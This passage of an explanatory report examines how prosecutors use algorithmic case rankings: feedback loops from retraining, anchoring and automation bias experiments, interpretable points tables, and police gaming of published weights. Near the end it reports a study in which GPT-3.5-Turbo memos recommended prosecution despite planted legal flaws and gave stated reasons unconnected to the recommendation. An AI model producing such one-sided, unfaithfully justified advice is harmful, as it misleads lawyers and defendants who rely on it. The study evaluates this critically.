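The second weekly list contained the 1,000 files least likely to finish soon, and Sobrino and colleagues had to estimate which of them were too old to prosecute. Under the state's penal code, the time limit for a crime that carries a prison term is the midpoint between the minimum and maximum sentences, but at least three years. A crime punishable by four to ten years, for example, can no longer be prosecuted after seven. The researchers could only estimate because the database sorts cases into 183 broad categories, many of which cover offences with different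 sentences, and does not record the legal steps that can interrupt the time limit.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share flagged among 1,000 files drawn at random, 23.0% in the text and 5.1% in the tables, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributes to the 319 or so files flagged on the middle assumption. The model finds only somewhat more old files than a random draw would if the 23.0% figure is right, but about six times as many if the 5.1% figure is right.

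The second list gives a stalled file some chance of being read. But by then the remaining question may be whether to close the file for good, which is little help to a victim whose case someone could have pursued two years earlier. Nothing prompts prosecutors to read the files between the two lists, which show too little activity for the top 300 and too much for the bottom 1,000.

### A list of 150 people in Los Angeles

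The Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which prosecutes misdemeanours, has worked on a list that picks people instead of cases. One of its units wanted to offer social services to people who kept returning to the criminal justice system, for instance through diversion, which lets someone avoid ordinary sentencing by accepting help. Staff would have to write each person's plan in advance, because there was too little time between booking and decision. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model to choose the 150 people most likely to have a new case or jail booking within six months. They chose 150 because the unit might be able to handle that many.

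At the start of 2017, the records listed 415,614 people with more than one previous case or booking. Over the next six months, 18,374 of them (4.4%) returned. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 (73%) returned. For a stricter test, the researchers made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had the data, and 104 of the 150 (69%) returned.

The predictions were good, with the list right almost three times out of four, but the 109 made up only about 0.6% of the people who came back, all of whom the unit might have wanted to help. A better model could not have raised that share much, because even a perfect list of 150 would have reached fewer than 1% of them.

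Hispanic people made up a smaller share of the 150-person list than of the people who returned. Rodolfa and colleagues calculated that if the office expanded the list to 218 people, returning members of each racial or ethnic group would be equally likely to be on it. The office could also keep the list at 150 and use a different cutoff for each group, which would lower precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or about three fewer correct names. They also worked out versions that gave more places to groups with higher return rates. The choice among these options is a policy decision, and the researchers treated it as the office's to make.

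They paid most attention to people whom the list wrongly left out, because wrongly including someone does that person almost no harm. A plan takes effect only if the person returns, so a plan for someone who stays away only wastes staff time. If a programme used the same scores to seek harsher treatment, the people wrongly included would suffer most. The office was still putting the system in place when the paper came out, so it is not known whether the plans helped anyone.

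### When closures train the next model

Most offices will want to retrain a model from time to time, since laws and habits change. By then, the records will include cases that lawyers closed because they were on the list, so the new model will learn partly from the effects of the old one.

Suppose a type of file has a 30% chance of finishing within six months when there is no list, and that once lists are in use, lawyers give more attention to files with higher scores, which adds half of a file's score to that chance. The first model, trained on old records, gives these files a score of 30%. Under its lists, 30 + 15 = 45% of them finish. The next model, trained on those results, gives them 45%, which raises the finishing rate to 52.5%. With each new model, the score and the finishing rate climb towards 60%. At 60% the score is accurate again, but half of that finishing rate comes from the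 list itself.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues study a similar process in medicine, where doctors use a score to prevent what it predicts. If a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors may stop prescribing the drug to the patients at risk. Fewer of those patients then need emergency care, and a model trained on the new records underestimates the drug's danger. The researchers prove that repeated retraining can either settle at a point where the model predicts its own effect or swing between two values. In Zacatecas the list helps bring about the predicted outcome, so the scores in the example rise steadily instead of swinging.

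*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of a recommender system whose decisions had a reinforcing effect. Each decision moved the chance of the predicted outcome by 20% in its own direction. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps of use and retraining, its predictions had settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the error depends on the numbers used in the simulation, but the result suggests that small differences between groups could grow even if nobody treats the groups differently on purpose.

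No one has yet observed this feedback loop in a prosecutor's office. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) explains that changed outcomes create a loop only if someone uses them again, for instance to retrain the model. A points table that an office never refits has no such loop, though it will slowly go out of date. The Zacatecas researchers retrained their models as they moved through the old records. If the office keeps retraining them once prosecutors use the lists, it will create a loop.

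Zacatecas could also have a faster feedback loop that needs no retraining. The model gives high scores to files with recent activity. When a lawyer records some progress on a listed file, that adds to its activity and can keep it near the top next week, even if the case is no closer to a resolution. An unlisted file gets no new activity and moves down the ranking.

A police modeller gave Veale and colleagues an example of a model learning where staff had looked. After a tip-off, his force began to investigate human trafficking at car washes, which it had rarely examined before. The model then predicted trafficking almost only at car washes. "We've essentially produced models that tell us where car washes are," he said. In this case a person first directed attention to the car washes, but a ranked list could direct attention in the same way every week.

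The Los Angeles design avoids most of this problem. A plan that hasn't been used yet can't affect whether the person comes back, so the office can still check its predictions against what happens. But if the plans work, the people who received them will come back less often after that, and they will look less risky in the records than they were.

The most direct remedy, which Liley and colleagues discuss, is to leave a random set of cases out of the scoring and train the next model on those alone. The people whose cases are left out lose whatever benefit the list brings, which for someone in jail could mean extra nights there. The planned Zacatecas trial would leave a random half of its high-scoring files to the normal routine. The office could use these files for retraining, but they would cover only six weeks of lists and include no low-scoring files for comparison.

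*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) describes an easier way to find out whether there is a feedback loop. The method adds a small random amount to some of a model's predictions and checks whether the model's later predictions shift as a result. A prosecutor's office could randomly raise or lower a few scores slightly, which would mostly swap files that were already close together in the ranking. If the files it had moved up got higher scores in later weeks, the office would know that its ranking was affecting the model's later scores.

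## How a score sways the judgment of a single case

Suppose an office prints the scores on its list, and a lawyer is reading about the man arrested after the bar fight, whose case scores 0.78. The other man in the fight has given no statement, but the police report mentions a barman who saw it. From the file alone, she would put the chance of dismissal at 40%. After seeing the score, she raises her estimate to 59% and asks the sheriff to release the arrested man. Whether she has made a mistake depends on why she changed her estimate.

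### Reasonable reliance, automation bias and anchoring

A first-year prosecutor who changes her mind after seeing the score may simply have learned something from it. The score draws on thousands of past decisions in her office, far more than she has seen. If prosecutors there usually drop cases like this one, she should take that into account even if the file looks promising to her.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, takes two forms. A prosecutor can act on a wrong flag, for instance by releasing a man without watching a video that shows him throwing the first punch. She can also miss a problem because the model didn't flag it. For example, she might overlook that a case near the bottom of the list rests on an illegal search because she assumes that low-ranked cases are sound.

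Anchoring can occur without any trust in the machine, because even an irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25%, according to *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* by the American federal judge Bennett (2014). People whose wheel stopped at 65 gave higher answers.

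Watching the lawyer handle one file would not distinguish these explanations, because under each of them she sees 0.78 and releases the man. An observer would have to vary what lawyers see, for example by giving several lawyers the same file with a score of 0.78, a score of 0.30 or no score, and adding clear video of the assault to some copies. Lawyers who rely on the score sensibly would use it when the file contains little evidence and disregard it when the video settles the matter, while lawyers with automation bias would release the man despite the video. To detect anchoring, the observer could tell some lawyers that the number came from a random draw. If their estimates still moved towards it, trust in the model could not be the reason.

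### What it would cost to follow the list blindly

The records that Lin and colleagues used to build the dismissal checklist allow a rough estimate of the damage from wrong flags. Prosecutors charged slightly more than one in five of the people with the highest score. A lawyer who released five of these people a day without reading their files would therefore free about one person a day whom the office would otherwise have charged, or roughly 365 a year, since the plan includes weekends.

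The true figure would probably be higher, because on some days fewer than five cases would have the top score. Prosecutors dismissed about 65% of the cases against men with a score of 2. If two of the five people had a score of 4 and the other three were men with a score of 2, the expected number of wrong releases would be 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.45. The office could still charge these people later, if the police could find them.

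The harm from missing unflagged cases is harder to estimate. The office reviews roughly 112 felony cases a week, and at a dismissal rate of 47% it would drop about 53 of them. Even if all 35 early reviews went to top-scoring cases, they would cover only about 28 of the 53. That leaves at least 25 people a week who would get no early review even though the office would later drop their cases. They would still get the ordinary review, and the list would do them no further harm unless lawyers began to treat the lack of a flag as a sign of a strong case.

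A lawyer who reads all five files but always agrees with the list makes the same errors as one who follows the list without reading any, so reading the files is worth her time only if she is willing to disagree.

### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

Researchers often measure the effect of a score with a quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

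The lawyer in the example started at 40%, saw a score of 78% and ended at 59%, so her weight on advice is (59 − 40) / (78 − 40) = 19/38 = 0.5. She moved halfway to the score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

No particular weight is too high in itself. Suppose that the lawyer's errors and the model's errors are independent and that neither errs in one direction on average. The most accurate combination then gives the model a weight of

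v(lawyer) / (v(lawyer) + v(model))

where v is the variance of each one's errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. If the lawyer's errors have twice the variance of the model's, the best weight is 2/3, and the lawyer in the example moved too little. In practice, their errors would overlap, because both look at the charges, so combining the two estimates would help less than this formula implies.

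Weight on advice is also unreliable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. If the lawyer starts at 76%, sees 78%, and then drops to 70% because she notices a second witness, her weight is (70 − 76) / (78 − 76) = −3. If she starts at exactly 78%, the formula divides by zero. It therefore can't measure an effect that matters in practice, when a lawyer who already agrees with the score takes it as confirmation and stops reading.

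In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) encountered this problem in an experiment with 1,096 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break the terms of their release before trial. The weights ranged from −6 to 5, though 86.2% were between 0 and 1.

An average weight can also mislead. In one version of the experiment, 220 people estimated each defendant's risk, always saw the model's estimate, and could then revise their own. Their average weight on advice was 0.32, meaning that on average they moved about a third of the way towards the model's estimate. But nearly all of that average came from people copying the model's number exactly, which they did 30.5% of the time when their first estimate differed from it. In the remaining cases, people either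 hardly moved or moved away from the advice about as much as towards it.

The most serious difficulty for a prosecutor's office is that the formula needs an initial estimate, and a lawyer working down a sorted list already knows something about how the model ranked each case before she reads its first page.

### Lay people with risk scores

Early experiments on algorithmic advice in criminal justice mostly used members of the public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one from 2019 by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That effect is small, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often people initially disagreed with the algorithm, because those who already agreed had no reason to change their predictions.

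In another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. Noti and Chen later found the same pattern. They scored each prediction as 1 minus its squared error. People without advice averaged 0.719, people who always saw it averaged 0.770, and the algorithm averaged about 0.80, so the advice closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm.

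On average these people relied on the model too little, but they also followed it at the wrong times. Noti and Chen reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment and found that in 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final prediction worse in 32% of those cases, or about 12% of all predictions (0.36 × 0.32).

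How often people see advice may also affect how much weight they give it. When Noti and Chen showed advice for a random third or so of the defendants, people gave it an average weight of 0.77 instead of 0.32. Within that group, those who happened to get advice less often gave it more weight. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and discount it, though they did not test this. If lawyers behave the same way, an office that flags five files a day might influence them more per file than one that prints a score on every file.

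Advice can also change how people judge cases before they see the score. People who made all their predictions without advice gave a risk of zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their predictions were on average. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero, even in the first estimate they made for each defendant, before seeing the algorithm's. Weight on advice doesn't capture this effect, because it is calculated as if the first estimate were the person's unaided opinion.

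### People who work with the tool

People paid to take part in online studies may not behave like officials, so *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) included people with relevant expertise. It used a new version of Catalonia's prison risk tool, renamed RiskEval for the study. Prison staff there complete 43 items about an inmate, and the tool uses 23 of them to estimate the risk of a violent offence after release.

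The participants were 393 members of the public, 25 data scientists and 29 people the researchers call domain experts. Twenty-five of these experts were professionals in fields such as criminology, psychology and social work, including some who used the tool at work, and the other four were master's students in criminology. Everyone judged the same 11 cases, which the researchers had assembled from parts of real ones. Participants first gave their own estimate, and all except the control groups then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

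The domain experts revised 37% of their predictions, members of the public about 26% and data scientists 13%. This is some evidence against the idea that professional knowledge makes people ignore a score. But people can revise an estimate without over-relying on the tool, and the experts may have had good reason to trust one built for their work. The groups were also small, with 29 experts making about 320 predictions in total.

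The gains in accuracy were modest. Among the data scientists and domain experts, AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.09 after they saw the algorithm's estimate, and few of the differences from the control groups were statistically significant. One group of the public improved from 0.58 to 0.67, but the control group, whose members never saw the algorithm, scored 0.65. The control group had only 17 people, so comparisons with it are not very firm. As in Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases.

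Portela and colleagues also held group discussions with 13 of the participants. Some professionals said when they fill in the tool at work, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the total matches their own view of the inmate. The score then records a judgment the official has already made, and frequent agreement with it would not measure the tool's influence. Prosecutors could not easily adjust the dismissal checklist this way, because the police propose the charges that determine most of the points.

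### Random numbers and criminal sentences

The evidence on anchoring involves more legal professionals, including prosecutors, although the numbers they saw did not come from algorithms. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) ran four experiments in Germany. In the first, judges and prosecutors read about a rape case and imagined a phone call from a journalist, who asked some of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and others whether it would be higher or lower than three. Bennett reports that the average sentence was 25.4 months after the low number and 33.4 months after the high one, with no difference between judges and prosecutors. Raising the number by 24 months therefore raised the average sentence by 8 months, a third as much.

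*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes in detail two further experiments, both using the case of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. In one, the researchers told practising judges and prosecutors, who had 13 years of experience on average, that the prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation was a random number. Those who saw nine gave longer sentences. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of these lawyers said the number was not relevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences on average.

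Englich reports that experienced judges in these experiments were just as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences. In an earlier study, a computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who heard the student demand 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who heard a demand of 12 months.

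American judges have shown similar effects in civil cases. Bennett describes a study in which 167 federal magistrate judges decided how much to award a man who was left in a wheelchair by a delivery truck. Some of them first had to rule on a motion based on the plainly wrong claim that his losses were below $75,000. Those judges awarded him $882,000 on average, while the judges who had seen no such motion awarded $1,249,000.

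*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), the first meta-analysis of this research, combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.73. If decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person who saw a high anchor would, about 66% of the time, give a higher number than a randomly chosen person who saw none. Studies without a control group produced a larger average effect of 0.91 standard deviations.

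The researchers found signs of publication bias. Journals may have published the striking results and left out the dull ones, so the true effects could be smaller. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor matter, which qualifies the German finding that experience does not help.

A number can affect a judgment even if it doesn't come first. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced the sentence, and their order made no difference. The results best fitted the idea that each recommendation influenced different people. A prosecutor's office therefore could not assume that a second number in the file would cancel the model score's effect on each lawyer.

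### Would a number change a yes-or-no decision?

In nearly all of these experiments, participants gave a number, such as months in prison or an amount of money, but a prosecutor chooses between charging and dismissing. Whether anchoring would affect that choice depends partly on how anchoring works, which psychologists disagree about.

According to selective accessibility theory, a person who compares a case with a number thinks of reasons why that number might be right, and those reasons then come to mind more easily. A lawyer who sees a 78% chance of dismissal would notice the missing statement before the barman, and might come to see the case itself as weaker. According to scale distortion theory, the number changes only how people use the scale. The lawyer would say 59% instead of 40% but think no worse of the evidence, so the decision to charge might not change.

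Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither theory. The fourth experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack supports the first theory, because people who had seen a high number thought of incriminating arguments more readily. Englich also cites studies of injury claims in which a larger demand made people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury, which is close to the kind of judgment a prosecutor makes. But one of those studies suggested that a larger demand increased the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was, which fits scale distortion better.

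In 2005 the Supreme Court made the US federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Judges gained considerable freedom to depart from the guideline range, and many disliked the guidelines, yet the length of most sentences barely changed. Bennett thinks anchoring explains this. If he is right, an official number can keep much of its influence after it stops being binding. Other explanations are possible. Judges still had to calculate the range, higher courts still reviewed their sentences, and some judges may have agreed with the guidelines or stayed with what they knew.

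He proposes changing the order of the report that judges read before sentencing. The judge would read about the defendant, write down a tentative range, and only then see the guideline calculation. Noti and Chen's experiment used a similar order, because earlier research had found that people predicted best when they formed an opinion before seeing the advice. A prosecutor's office could hold back the score until the lawyer had recorded her own view, as long as the files did not reach her in order of rank.

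### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official might also follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person's group and resist it when it doesn't. Researchers in public administration call this selective adherence. A lawyer might release a white student with a score of 4 straight away, but look for reasons to hold a Black man with the same score. The outcomes would then be unequal even if the checklist were perfectly calibrated by race.

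Some evidence suggests that lay people respond to an algorithm's advice differently for Black and white defendants. They did so in every version of the earlier experiment that Noti and Chen built on. Noti and Chen found this disparity on only one of their two measures when people always saw the advice, and on neither when a second model showed the advice only where it was likely to help. Field research on Virginia's sentencing tool, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, suggests that race also affected how judges departed from its advice.

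A researcher could check for this among prosecutors by giving them files and scores that are identical except for details that suggest the person's race. Actual release rates would be harder to interpret, because two people with the same score can have very different evidence against them.

### Little sign of over-reliance among judges

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. They found no evidence for legal scholars' worry that judges will defer to risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of the tools' recommendations shrank over time.

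Their review is useful, but it is not a systematic search, so it may have missed studies, and the good field evidence covers only a few tools. It is also more informative about automation bias than about anchoring, because an official can override a score and still be influenced by it. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance of dismissal at 40%, sees a score of 78%, and moves to 49%. She overrides the advice and charges the man because she still thinks dismissal is less likely than not. A record of her decisions would show no effect, although her weight on advice was 0.24.

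A score's influence also depends on what other information the decision-maker has and how much time there is to consider it. A judge at a bail hearing usually hears from lawyers on both sides, who can point out what a score leaves out, while a prosecutor reviewing a new arrest has mainly the police reports. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Under Lin and colleagues' plan, lawyers would use the list only in their spare hours, so they should have time to question it. Prosecutors in Zacatecas, with 300 listed files a week, would have much less time.

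## Whether a readable model helps people catch its errors

A lawyer who can see the arithmetic behind a score might be less likely to over-rely on it. Lin and colleagues built their checklist as an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its factors and weights and apply them by hand. They wanted prosecutors to trust it and outsiders to be able to examine it. They did not test whether lawyers who can read a model are better at noticing when it is wrong.

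### The case for a model people can read

Lin and colleagues argue that the office and anyone else with an interest should be able to examine the model as they would any other important policy, because the order of review can affect how long someone stays in jail. A defence lawyer could see from the table that an arrested person loses two points for a theft charge but only one for an assault charge, and could ask the office to justify the difference.

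The office could also change a weight. If it did not want domestic violence arrests at the top of its early-release list, it could subtract three points for each such charge, and a man booked on a single one would drop from 4 to 1. His total would then reflect the office's policy as well as its past dismissals. It would probably predict dismissal less well, but anyone could see what had changed.

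In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin want the law to require this kind of openness. They call a model a black box if it is too complex for people to understand or if its designers conceal how it works. A glass box is a model whose workings lawyers, judges and jurors can all follow. Garrett and Rudin would make the government justify any use of a black box in a criminal case, though they do not claim that criminal courts should use AI at all.

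Their position is easier to defend if interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), they call the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a misconception and cite research from criminal law. Some of the evidence comes from Rudin's own group. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared models that predict reoffending, using data from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida. The black boxes did not do significantly better than the interpretable models on any of the 12 prediction tasks, which covered six types of crime over six months and two years.

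The results for prosecutors' lists are less favourable to readable models, since the most complex models beat the simpler ones both at predicting dismissals and in Zacatecas. But only the complex models used the police narrative, so the dismissal figures do not isolate the effect of readability. A checklist with a row for video evidence might close some of the gap.

Openness also makes it easier to find mistakes in the data. Wang and colleagues note that when a company keeps its formula secret, as with the commercial risk tool COMPAS, it is hard to check that a score rests on correct inputs. If a clerk wrongly marked an arrest as gang-related on the checklist, a lawyer who redid the sum would find the missing point. Errors are harder to catch when every input is correct but the case is unusual.

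### What the points show about one assault arrest

The man arrested after the bar fight and booked on a single assault charge scores 3, one below the maximum, so his file goes near the top of the list.

A lawyer who looks at the table can see that the man's score is high because almost nothing on the list counts against him. The officer proposed only one charge, prosecutors have filed no felony case against him in the past 12 months, and the booking record mentions neither a gang nor an elderly victim.

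Now suppose that on Friday afternoon the barman tells the police he saw the man throw the first punch. This may be the most important fact in the case, but the total is still 3. The points also can't show how badly the other man was hurt, or whether prosecutors filed a felony case against the arrested man 13 months ago.

The table has no row for witnesses, so the lawyer can be certain that the score takes no account of the barman. If the score came from one of the complex models, which searched police reports for signs of witness interviews, she could not easily tell whether it already reflected what he said. This is probably the best argument that a readable model protects people in individual cases, but the protection depends on the lawyer thinking to compare the table with the file.

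### Experiments with visible weights

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people make that kind of comparison. Across the experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of flats with a model's help.

In the first, 1,250 people priced flats on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of the model, or no model. The model used either two facts about each flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone could see all eight facts. The four versions gave the same price for every flat but one, so any difference in behaviour on the flats with matching prices came from how the researchers presented the model.

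Participants practised on ten flats, learning the true price of each, and then saw 12 more. For each of the 12, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom flats, one with two bathrooms and the other, which was invented, with three. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

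People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, which suggests they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model followed theirs. Both groups would have done better on average by adopting their model's price.

For the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. This is surprising, because the weights showed that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, which made the error easy to explain. For the two-bathroom flat, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how closely they followed the model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American homes, gave much the same results.

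Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. People who could see the model's weights may have been too busy with them to notice how odd the flat was. Participants may also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights guessed higher, closer to the model's actual price.

The third experiment changed the order by having about 1,000 people price all 12 flats before they heard about any model. They could then revise their estimates. Seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its prices for the unusual flats, but it did not make them better either.

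In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-fact model without first guessing its prediction. Visible weights again led people to stay closer to the model's price on two flats that it had badly overpriced, so anchoring on those guesses can't fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a red message saying that these flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people depart from the model's price, and among those who saw it, visible weights made no significant difference.

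The third experiment is another reason for a prosecutor's office to have lawyers record their own view before they see the score. The fourth suggests putting a notice on any file with a report added after a clerk calculated the score. The notice would not need to indicate whether the report mattered. In the bar fight case, it would prompt the lawyer to look for the barman's statement.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about prosecutors, who know much more about witnesses than most people know about Manhattan property. The checklist's small whole numbers are also easier to understand than eight weights in dollars, and the researchers acknowledge that experts might behave differently. But visible weights did not help people correct the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments, so an office should not assume that printing the points on each file will make its lawyers more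 careful.

The weights did help the researchers. They invented the three-bathroom flat because they could see how much bathrooms counted in the model, and they say such checking would have been harder with a black box. An auditor with enough time could study the dismissal checklist in the same way, notice that it has no row for witnesses, and recommend the notice about new reports. That is a good reason to publish the table, even if it does little for a lawyer who has to read several files quickly.

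### Understanding a score and deciding a case

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a tool people can understand may still do little to help them decide. He lists six things that good decision support should help people do: identify their options, foresee the possible outcomes of each, judge which outcomes are likely, see how those outcomes affect the people involved, weigh one consideration against another, and understand how the tool works and when it fails.

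By this standard, the checklist does well on understanding and gives some help with likelihood, since it estimates how often the office dismissed similar cases. It does not help with the rest. The lawyer in the bar fight case could release the arrested man now, keep him until the police have interviewed the barman, or ask for any video. The points do not help her compare these options, which affect both the injured man's safety and how many nights the arrested man may spend in jail.

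Miller also doubts that people pay much attention to explanations. He cites experiments in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance on a system's recommendations and sometimes increased it. In another experiment he cites, people felt they understood explanations that contained no useful information. His own team watched expert board-game players use an AI assistant, and many players did not really engage with its advice or its reasons. But he also cites studies in which explanations did help.

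Miller proposes tools that present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the bar fight, such a tool might list the missing statement from the injured man as a reason to dismiss and the barman's account as a reason to charge. At a talk, he described two friends: one always gives an opinion and defends it, while the other asks for your opinion and tests it. All but three of more than 100 people preferred the second friend.

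This question was about what people would like, so it provides no evidence that they would decide better. Miller's proposal is a position paper and reports no trial of such a tool. In one experiment he cites, making people commit to a decision before seeing the advice slightly reduced over-reliance, but it was the method they liked least. He recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. It might suit a charging review of one to two hours, but it would be hard to apply to 300 listed files a week.

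### What police could do with the points

If an office publishes its model's weights, the police can read them too. Lin and colleagues worry that officers would then neglect the cases prosecutors usually dismiss, but they also see a possible benefit in police and prosecutors working on the same cases.

Officers could also add charges to move someone down the list. An extra drug charge would lower the bar-fight man's total from 3 to 0, and an extra theft charge would lower it to −1. If the office prioritises only positive totals, either charge would remove him from the early-review list. An officer who thinks he should stay in jail over the weekend would therefore have a reason to add one.

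The checklist has no row for evidence, so an officer who tracks down a witness improves the case without changing its score. If officers responded to the published weights at all, they could most easily affect the ranking through the charges.

The checklist would also become less accurate if officers began adding charges to change people's places in the list. Its weight for having several charges reflects how officers charged people in 2013 and 2014, when a second charge had no such effect. If officers added charges for that purpose, more of the cases with two charges would be weak, and the low score would hold back people whom prosecutors were likely to release.

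Keeping the weights secret would make it harder for police to influence the rankings through the charges they choose, but it would also prevent defence lawyers and other outsiders from checking the weights. Secrecy might not work for long, because officers could notice which arrests led to early releases. It would be better to publish the weights and watch for changes in, for example, the average number of charges per arrest and how many of them prosecutors keep. A rise in charges that prosecutors then dropped would be a warning sign, though the police might have other reasons for charging people differently.

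### Written reasons from a language model

Unlike a points table, a language model can read the barman's statement and discuss it in a memo. Companies already sell prosecutors software that drafts charges and legal memos. A memo looks even easier to check than a checklist, because its reasons are in ordinary sentences.

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested how well such memos respond to the facts. They took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and wrote a second version of each with a legal flaw. They used 30 different names for the suspect, half typical of Black men and half of white men. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the memos from four prompts, two for a prosecutor and two for a defence lawyer. They ran every combination of report version, name and prompt 30 times, which produced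 144,000 memos.

Each memo came with a score out of 100, and a score above 50 favoured prosecution. With the more detailed of the two prosecutor's prompts, the average score for the original reports was about 80, based on the researchers' regression. A minor flaw lowered it to about 76 and a moderate one to about 74. Only a severe flaw, such as the police identifying the wrong person, brought it just below 50. The suspect's race changed the score by about half a point.

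In one report, officers stopped someone for handing out flyers on a public pavement, an activity the US Constitution protects, then searched them and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence, but did not mention that a court would probably exclude the drugs as evidence.

Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards prosecution by default. Their best evidence is its small response to planted flaws. The high averages on the original reports are harder to interpret, because the researchers did not ask prosecutors to assess the same reports. The defence prompts add less evidence than they seem to, because the researchers used them to ask what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a high number could be a correct forecast.

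The study measured only the model's output. No lawyer used the memos to decide a case, so it is unknown whether the memos would have led anyone to charge more people. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far behind current models. The researchers expect newer ones to reason better about law but to have biases of their own.

As with written reasons generally, the reason a memo gives may not be what produced its recommendation. The model generates both as text, and a sentence about "public safety" has no fixed connection to the recommendation. The checklist, by contrast, subtracts one point for an assault charge, and that is exactly how much the charge affects the score.

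About 36% of the memos that mentioned a legal problem still recommended prosecution. That figure is rough, because the researchers' keywords for legal problems included ordinary words such as "accused" and "footage". But in one memo for a defence lawyer, the model wrote that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine and still predicted that the prosecutor would file charges. A supervisor who checked only whether the memo mentioned the test would have found nothing wrong.

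Correcting the model is also harder than changing a weight. A clerk could work out by hand how a new weight would affect every case on the morning's list, but an office that rewrites the model's instructions can't tell in advance what effect that will have. Changing the detailed prompt from a defence lawyer's to a prosecutor's raised the average by about seven points on the original reports, and the researchers had to generate thousands of memos to find that out.

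## Why officials follow advice or depart from it

A prosecutor who releases a man because the model rated his case as likely to fail may be showing a bias such as anchoring, but she may also have sound reasons. She may have learned something new about the case from the rating, or she may want to be able to cite it in her defense if he attacks someone after his release. When she keeps a man in jail despite such a rating, she may have information that wasn't in the model, or she may have a goal that it doesn't measure, such as convicting more people who assault their partners.

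An office that wants to change how its lawyers use a list has to find out which of these reasons matters most. More accurate scores would help a lawyer who wants information but would do little for one who fears blame. Most of the evidence comes from judges and magistrates, and the only experiment designed for prosecutors has no published results.

### What the model knows and what the official knows

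Officials have good reason to consult a model trained on thousands of cases. In discussions with Portela and colleagues about Catalonia's prison risk tool, some professionals wanted to use it for training, to make decisions more uniform and to double-check their own predictions, but they did not expect to let it decide alone.

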